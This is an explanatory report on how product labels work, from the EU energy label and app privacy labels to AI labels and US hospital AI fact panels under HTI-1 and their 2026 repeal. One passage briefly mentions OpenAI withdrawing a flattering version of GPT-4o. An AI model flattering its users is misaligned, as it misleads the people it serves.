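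As appliances become more efficient, the upper classes of the EU energy label fill up. Once most fridges had an A, the letter no longer helped buyers choose, and manufacturers had no higher class to aim for. Moving the boundaries would have turned many A appliances into Cs or Ds overnight, which manufacturers disliked, so EU lawmakers added plus signs instead. This weakened the label. When Stefanie Heinzle and Rolf Wüstenhagen tested both scales on German television buyers, efficiency influenced their choices less on the scale with plus signs. By 2017, minimum standards had also emptied the lower classes, so most fridges on sale fell into only three of the seven classes.

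The 2017 law requires the Commission to review a label for a possible reset when it expects further technical progress and estimates that 30% of products sold are in class A, or 50% in A and B. The Commission aims to set class boundaries that last at least ten years. AI efficiency changes too fast for that timetable, but a similar trigger with a shorter interval could let an AI label keep fixed thresholds instead of grading models against each other.

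The label's figures are only fairly reliable. In a 2020 report, the European Court of Auditors cited a Commission estimate that 10% to 25% of products on the market didn't comply with the EU's efficiency and labelling rules, and that this lost about a tenth of the expected energy savings. The auditors concluded that the policy had contributed effectively to energy efficiency, but warned that the Commission probably overstated the savings, because its calculation assumed that every product complied and used as much energy at home as in the laboratory.

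### The privacy nutrition label

Software had nutrition-style labels before anyone proposed one for AI. Patrick Kelley and colleagues designed the 2009 privacy label from Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft that Holland and colleagues cited. It was a table with a row for each kind of data, a column for each use, and coloured cells. The first test had only 24 participants, but a follow-up with 764 people online confirmed that facts were easier to find in the label than in an ordinary policy. A short text in a standard format also did better than ordinary policies, so the fixed structure may matter more than the resemblance to a food label.

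All of those labels were correct, because the researchers had filled them in. Apple began requiring privacy labels in its App Store in December 2020 and let developers fill them in. An app's label sorts the data it collects under headings such as "Data Used to Track You" and "Data Linked to You". Apple told readers in small print that it had not verified the information.

Within weeks the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler checked about two dozen apps and found more than a dozen labels false or misleading. One was for a slime simulator that claimed to collect no data but sent information identifying his phone to Facebook, Google and other companies. In 2022 Konrad Kollnig and colleagues at Oxford looked at a larger group of apps that declared no data collection. About 80% contained at least one tracking library (ready-made code that can send data about users to another company), and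 about 69% contacted a known tracking service when first opened.

*Lalaine* (2022) systematically checked apps' privacy labels using software of the same name, which operates an app's screens automatically, inspects its code and the data it sends, and compares the result with the label. Across 5,102 apps, it found 3,423 cases in which the label didn't match the app's behaviour, including some in well-known apps. The causes included third-party code whose data collection the developer didn't fully understand, and confusing guidance on filling in the label.

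Many of the false labels were therefore probably honest mistakes. This is a problem for self-declared AI labels too, because a company that builds a product on someone else's model is in much the same position. Twilio can state on its label what it does with customers' data, but it relies on its vendor to know what happens inside the model, so a fine for lying wouldn't prevent errors that Twilio doesn't know about.

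The evidence on users is mixed. In 2022 Shikun Zhang and colleagues interviewed 24 iPhone users, who found the labels' terms unfamiliar and the structure confusing, and couldn't connect what they read to the privacy settings on their phones. A 2024 follow-up by Yanzi Lin and colleagues compared Apple's labels with the similar ones Google has required on Android since 2022. Most of the 24 interviewees missed important information because they never opened the sections containing it. This problem is easy to avoid on a cereal box, where everything is on one surface.

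App privacy labels may have affected demand for apps. Bo Bian, Xinchen Ma and Huan Tang compared the iPhone and Android versions of the same apps when only the iPhone version had a label. After a label appeared, weekly downloads of the average iPhone app fell by about 14% relative to the Android version, and the fall was larger for apps that collected more data. Apple was also restricting tracking around then, which made it harder to advertise apps, so the label may not explain the whole drop. A few attentive users could cause a noticeable fall even if most people never read the label.

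Accuracy matters more if buyers react to the labels. A developer that honestly lists its tracking then loses downloads to a rival that falsely declares none, and the loss grows as people trust the labels more. Privacy-conscious users can end up installing the apps they were trying to avoid.

### Which conditions AI labels meet

In both of the clearest successes, trans fat and sugar in Chilean drinks, the label drew attention to a few quantities, and nearly everyone agreed whether more or less of each was better. Authorities could measure the contents of the product, and manufacturers could change the recipe but couldn't leave the label off the worst products. The table compares other labels on the same points, using rough judgements.

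| Label | Few quantities | Agreed direction of "better" | Outside checks | Makers can improve the result | Bad products must carry it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trans fat line | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chile's warnings | Yes | Yes | Yes, imperfect | Yes | Yes |
| EU fridge label | Yes | Yes | Yes, imperfect | Yes | Yes |
| Nutri-Score | One grade from several | Mostly | Yes | Partly | No |
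| Apple's privacy labels | No | Mostly | Weak | Yes | Yes |
| AI Energy Score | Yes | Yes, for equal answers | Mainly open models | Yes | No |
| ImpactBench | No | Partly | Yes | Probably | Yes, if tested |
| Twilio's panel | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |

The AI Energy Score is the closest equivalent to the energy label on fridges. Its largest weakness is coverage, because developers of closed models that use a lot of electricity can choose not to submit them, just as manufacturers of unhealthy food can choose not to display Nutri-Score. Making the score compulsory for widely used models would fix this, provided that someone other than the developer could repeat the test.

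ImpactBench, by contrast, tests models without needing the companies' cooperation, so a developer can't avoid a bad grade by declining to take part. But its grades summarise 809 metrics, and people disagree about some of what they measure, such as when a chatbot should stop helping a student. A label limited to a few behaviours that almost nobody defends, such as inventing facts or encouraging self-harm, would be more likely to change what developers do.

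Developers can respond, often faster than a food company can reformulate a drink. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o within three days. However, a developer that trains a model on the published test conversations may get a better grade without changing how the model treats real users, whereas a drink that passes a sugar test does contain less sugar. Keeping some of the test conversations secret would make this harder. A regulator could also compare the grades with samples of real conversations, as researchers compared the trans fat on American labels with the trans fat in Americans' blood.

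## AI labels for hospital software in the United States

No law requires the AI labels described so far, but the US government has required labels for hospital software. Since January 2025, companies have had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply with certified patient-record systems. In October 2026 the government decided to drop the requirement, which ends on 28 December. One of its main reasons was that it had found no evidence that anyone used the information.

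### A one-page label for a sepsis alarm

Short labels for medical AI predate the federal rule. In 2020 Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University published Model Facts, a one-page label for doctors and nurses. Their example describes a Duke model that estimates an adult emergency department patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within four hours.

| Part of the label | What it covers in the sepsis example |
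|---|---|
| Heading | Model's name, hospital, version, and dates of approval and last update |
| Summary | What the model does and who developed it |
| Mechanism | What it predicts, for which patients and how often, and where its training data came from |
| Validation and performance | Accuracy figures from different sets of patients |
| Uses and directions | Who should review the patients it flags, and what to test before using it elsewhere |
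| Warnings | Harm from wrong predictions, and unsuitable settings such as intensive care |
| Other information | Definition of sepsis used, and related publications |

The label includes directions and warnings, so it is more like a medicine leaflet than a nutrition label. It also lists reasons to stop using the model, such as large changes in the hospital's data. Sendak and colleagues presented the format without testing whether clinicians would read or understand it.

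Andrew Wong and colleagues showed in 2021 why a hospital might want such facts. They tested a sepsis model from Epic, a leading American supplier of hospital record software, on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it. A label with a blank line for independent test results would have given buyers a reason to test the model themselves.

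### Thirty-one facts about each tool

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, certifies electronic health records. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to participate in some Medicare programmes. Nearly all non-federal acute-care hospitals in the United States use certified software, according to the California Department of Justice (2026).

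In December 2023 ONC issued a rule known as HTI-1, which set new requirements for software that supports medical decisions. After 31 December 2024, these requirements became the only option for certified electronic health records (ONC, 2024). Developers that supplied a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alarm or a readmission risk score, had to give users 31 "source attributes" in nine groups.

| Group | Attributes | Examples |
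|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Developer, funding source, what the tool predicts |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended patients and users, role in the decision |
| Cautioned uses | 2 | Unsuitable settings, known risks and limits |
| Development and inputs | 4 | How developers chose the training data, use of race or age as an input |
| Fairness in development | 2 | Steps taken to reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool elsewhere, and on which patients |
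| Measured performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness in test data, studies of patient outcomes |
| Ongoing maintenance | 4 | How often the developer checks accuracy, results in local data |
| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates or corrects the tool |

Unlike ordinary model cards, this fact panel had compulsory lines. A developer with no outside validation could mark that information as unavailable, but it couldn't delete the line. The rule didn't prescribe a test or a measure of accuracy, so two sepsis tools could both have complete labels with figures that no hospital could compare. It also set no minimum accuracy, and developers filled in the labels themselves, so a tool as weak as the one Wong tested could legally have carried one.

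Developers had to write the attributes in plain language. They could display them directly, place them behind further clicks or link to them, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health-technology association. A nurse responding to an alarm might therefore have had to leave the patient's record to find out how accurate the alarm was. The FDA had concluded that shoppers use nutrition information more when it is on the front of the package, and there is little reason to expect busier hospital staff to search harder for information.

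The rule also left out many tools, including products that hospitals bought from other companies and connected themselves, because it covered only those that a certified developer supplied as part of its software. Hospitals could record the same attributes for these products in the certified software, but they would first have to get the facts from the companies that made them.

### A voluntary nutrition label

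The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies, developed a voluntary counterpart called the Applied Model Card and promoted it as a nutrition label for health AI. The card includes much of the same information as the federal attributes, such as intended patients, known risks, training data and funding. It adds a "key metrics" section on usefulness, fairness and safety, in which the developer gives a result, explains how to interpret it and describes the data behind it. These details are more helpful than a percentage alone, but developers still choose their own metrics and fill in the card themselves.

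CHAI introduced the cards in 36 health systems in 2025, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial, according to the California Department of Justice. It also collected more than 150 responses from its members, and about 90% of respondents rated transparency about AI as important. That is weak evidence of demand, because people who join a coalition for responsible AI are likely to value transparency, and their ratings don't show whether they would read the cards. The rollout to 36 health systems is better evidence, though the figure doesn't show how many of them ever turned down a product because of its card.

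### Why the government dropped the labels

In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, known as HTI-5, that would remove 34 of the 60 requirements in its certification programme and revise seven. The revisions included deleting the source attributes and a related duty on developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The final rule of 26 October 2026 removed only 14 requirements but still deleted the AI provisions, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026).

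The proposal cited the administration's executive orders and gave four other reasons, which the California Department of Justice quotes in its comments. ONC argued that most clinicians lack the time or training to use the attributes, and that no public evidence showed that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one. It said it had found no published research showing that the attributes helped health-care organisations evaluate or use AI. Certified developers had complained that technology companies selling similar products were not subject to the rule. Finally, ONC argued that removing the burden would encourage innovation.

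ONC gave much the same reasons in the final rule. According to Gayed (2026), in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investors' newsletter that favours the change, ONC said it had seen no benefits that justified the cost and that the requirement applied to a fairly limited group of developers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that ONC also considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and for the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

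ONC expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion, the present value of $108.1 million a year in perpetuity at a 7% discount rate. That total includes savings from lighter testing and from deleting the 14 requirements, many of which concern older technology, so the cost of the labels could account for a large or small share of it.

Passing responsibility to the FDA also leaves a gap, because many decision-support tools built into health records fall outside its review of medical devices. The American Medical Informatics Association, which represents more than 6,000 health data specialists, pointed out in its comments that recent FDA guidance had moved some of this software further outside the agency's oversight (AMIA, 2026). The anti-discrimination rule is the main federal protection left for those tools. It requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use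 race, sex, age or disability as an input, and the labels had a line for this information.

### The readers ONC was not counting

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the labels. Several objected that ONC had looked at the wrong group of readers, because the labels mainly served the people who choose, approve and monitor a hospital's software.

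The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) described transparency as useful to a health system's AI governance committees, which review software before and after the hospital starts using it. The committees can also use the information to train staff. AMIA conceded that doctors may not always open this information, but reported that its physician members would distrust a tool if they had no chance to see how it was trained.

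It also cited an American Medical Association survey in which 78% of doctors said it would be useful to know how an AI tool's performance is monitored, and 72% said the same of performance figures. Such surveys don't resolve ONC's complaint, because people can value information without acting on it. Shoppers, for example, tell researchers that they value nutrition labels, but the labels barely change what they buy.

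In August 2022 the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began asking hospitals about the decision-making software they bought. Many said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally couldn't see how the vendor had built its model, and some had removed race from the data without checking whether that reduced bias. These answers show that hospitals lacked the kind of information a label could give them. The inquiry began more than two years before the federal labels became compulsory, so the answers aren't evidence that those labels supplied it.

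One of the California Department of Justice's examples is a widely used algorithm that picked patients for extra care, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. It used a patient's predicted cost as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Because less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same level of need, the algorithm overlooked many Black patients. HTI-1 would have required a label for such a tool to state what the tool predicts. A committee that read "future health-care costs" on the label could have asked whether cost was a fair measure of need. But it could not have measured the bias from the label, because Obermeyer's team did that by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' actual health.

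Bonta argued that if doctors and nurses found the labels hard to use, ONC should be "revisiting, rather than retreating from" them. He added that a label with inadequate or misleading contents would be little use, and mentioned a settlement between Texas and a health-care AI company over false claims about its products. That case poses a problem for his side too, because HTI-1 let developers fill in their own labels. A revised rule would have needed independent checks as well as clearer wording.

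ONC's complaint about uneven coverage was fair. If two companies sell similar sepsis alarms and only one must publish its product's weaknesses, the label can put the more open company at a disadvantage, much as Apple's privacy labels could hurt an honest app developer. Bonta replied that the government shouldn't lower standards to match its least regulated companies. Proposing to extend the requirement to every predictive tool that a hospital connects to its records would have been a stronger reply, but ONC's certification programme covers only developers that join it, so this would probably have taken another law or another agency.

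The EHR Association (2026), the main trade group for record-software companies, broadly welcomed the final rule, though its first statement didn't mention the AI labels. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), published before the final decision, sided with the critics and reported warnings that HTI-5 would end the only federal transparency requirement for AI inside certified health records.

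### How much a missing study proves

Both sides had almost no data. ONC could cite only a lack of evidence that the labels worked, rather than evidence that they failed, and AMIA admitted that there was too little evidence to tell how effective they were. The requirement had been in force for just under a year when ONC published its proposal.

A rough calculation shows how little a missing study proves after so short a time. Suppose that the labels were as likely to help as not. Suppose too that if they did help, there was a 5% chance that someone would publish a study showing it within a year, and that useless labels would never produce such a study. Finding no study then lowers the probability that they help from 50% to 49%:

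(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.487

After five years, the chance of such a study might be 60%. Finding none would then lower the probability to 29%, which would be a much better reason to repeal the rule. These percentages are invented, but 5% for the first year is plausible because hospitals buy software slowly and researchers take a long time to publish.

The lack of public evidence that anyone opened the labels is even less informative, because only the hospitals and their software suppliers could have known how often people did, and HTI-1 didn't require them to report it. AMIA asked ONC what literature review or monitoring it had relied on. If ONC had only searched for publications, it would probably have found nothing, however many people had read the labels.

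Still, ONC was right that a rule that costs money should eventually show some benefit. The rule's supporters offered surveys, examples of biased software and reports that hospitals ask vendors for model cards, but no case of an HTI-1 label stopping a hospital from using a bad tool. But developers had already paid to build the displays by the time ONC proposed to scrap them, so keeping the rule would have required them to pay only for upkeep. Keeping it for two or three more years and properly measuring its effects would have been better than a repeal based on a literature search that found nothing.

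### A better test of the labels

A proper evaluation would have started by recording who opened the labels, counting committee members and safety staff separately from clinicians. Bedside clicks alone are a poor measure of a label's effect. If a committee of eight at a hospital with 2,000 clinicians read the label for a sepsis alarm once and rejected the alarm, the record of bedside use would show no readers, even though the label had affected every patient who might have had sepsis.

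Evaluators would also have needed to check whether the labels were accurate. They could have tested a sample of tools, each on records from several hospitals, and compared the results with the developers' figures. A large gap would have suggested a need for outside checks, because a committee could not have made up for inaccurate labels by reading them carefully.

Researchers could have measured the labels' effect on hospitals' decisions by using the uneven coverage that ONC complained about. Tools from certified developers had labels from 2025, while similar tools from other companies often didn't. Suppose hospitals initially tested 30% of both kinds of tool on their own patients before use, and this share then rose to 50% for labelled tools and 42% for unlabelled ones. The labels would then account for about 8 points of the 20-point rise, and growing caution about AI in general for the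 other 12. The true effect might be larger, because a hospital that gets used to seeing the facts on these labels may start asking every company for them.

The final measures would have been those that matter to patients, such as how many cases of sepsis the tools missed, how many false alarms they raised, and whether they did worse for some groups than for others. The evaluation should also cover changes made by developers. Food manufacturers seem to have responded to labels more than shoppers did, and a software company that would otherwise have to leave the label's line for outside validation blank may decide to pay for a test. Any resulting improvement in the software would reach hospitals even if nobody there had read the label.

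Records from actual use can reveal things that a developer's label leaves out. Nonalgorithmic points to a pilot in which AI helps decide whether Medicare will pay for a treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and human review raised that to 84%, which means reviewers approved 58% of the requests that the AI hadn't. The public learned this from government records that a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit.

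### An institution as the reader

The most useful reader of a hospital label may be a committee with several weeks to review it. People usually picture a food label's reader as a shopper with a few seconds to spare, who needs only a few lines or a single letter. A committee can work through 31 attributes, ask the vendor about the gaps, test the tool on past patients and refuse to pay if the answers are poor. Comparable figures and access to the evidence behind them are therefore much more useful to a committee than brevity, the feature designers have copied most readily from the food panel.

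HTI-1 required developers to show the attributes to people who already used the software, so a hospital choosing between two suppliers had no legal right to see either company's labels. AMIA suggested a central or public collection of labels, which would let committees compare tools side by side. That revision would have been more useful than simplifying the wording for bedside staff.

From 28 December, hospitals that want the information will have to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to require updated information with each new version of the model. They will have to watch for declining accuracy themselves, because no federal certification rule will require developers to keep checking it. A large hospital group can do this, and can use CHAI's card as a ready-made form. A small rural hospital may have no AI committee and little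 power to change a supplier's standard contract.

ONC accepted this argument about bargaining power for another part of the same rule. It had proposed to remove all 13 privacy and security requirements, but kept them after health-care providers objected that they would have to verify these features themselves. Small and rural providers were the most worried, because they would struggle to get the features written into contracts. Gayed defends treating AI differently by arguing that buyers can't easily verify security, while how a company explains its AI is a design choice that the market can settle. But buyers also can't easily verify what data trained a model or how it performed at another hospital. The hospitals that answered Bonta's inquiry had already said that information was hidden behind "proprietary walls".

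An institution's interests can also differ from those of its patients. The California Department of Justice describes an algorithm at the University of California, San Francisco, that predicted which patients would miss an appointment so that the clinic could book a second patient into the same slot. Poor and marginalised patients were double-booked more often than others. A purchasing committee could have bought that tool because an accurate label showed that it predicted absences well. The clinic gained from full appointment slots, but double-booked patients who turned up had to share theirs.
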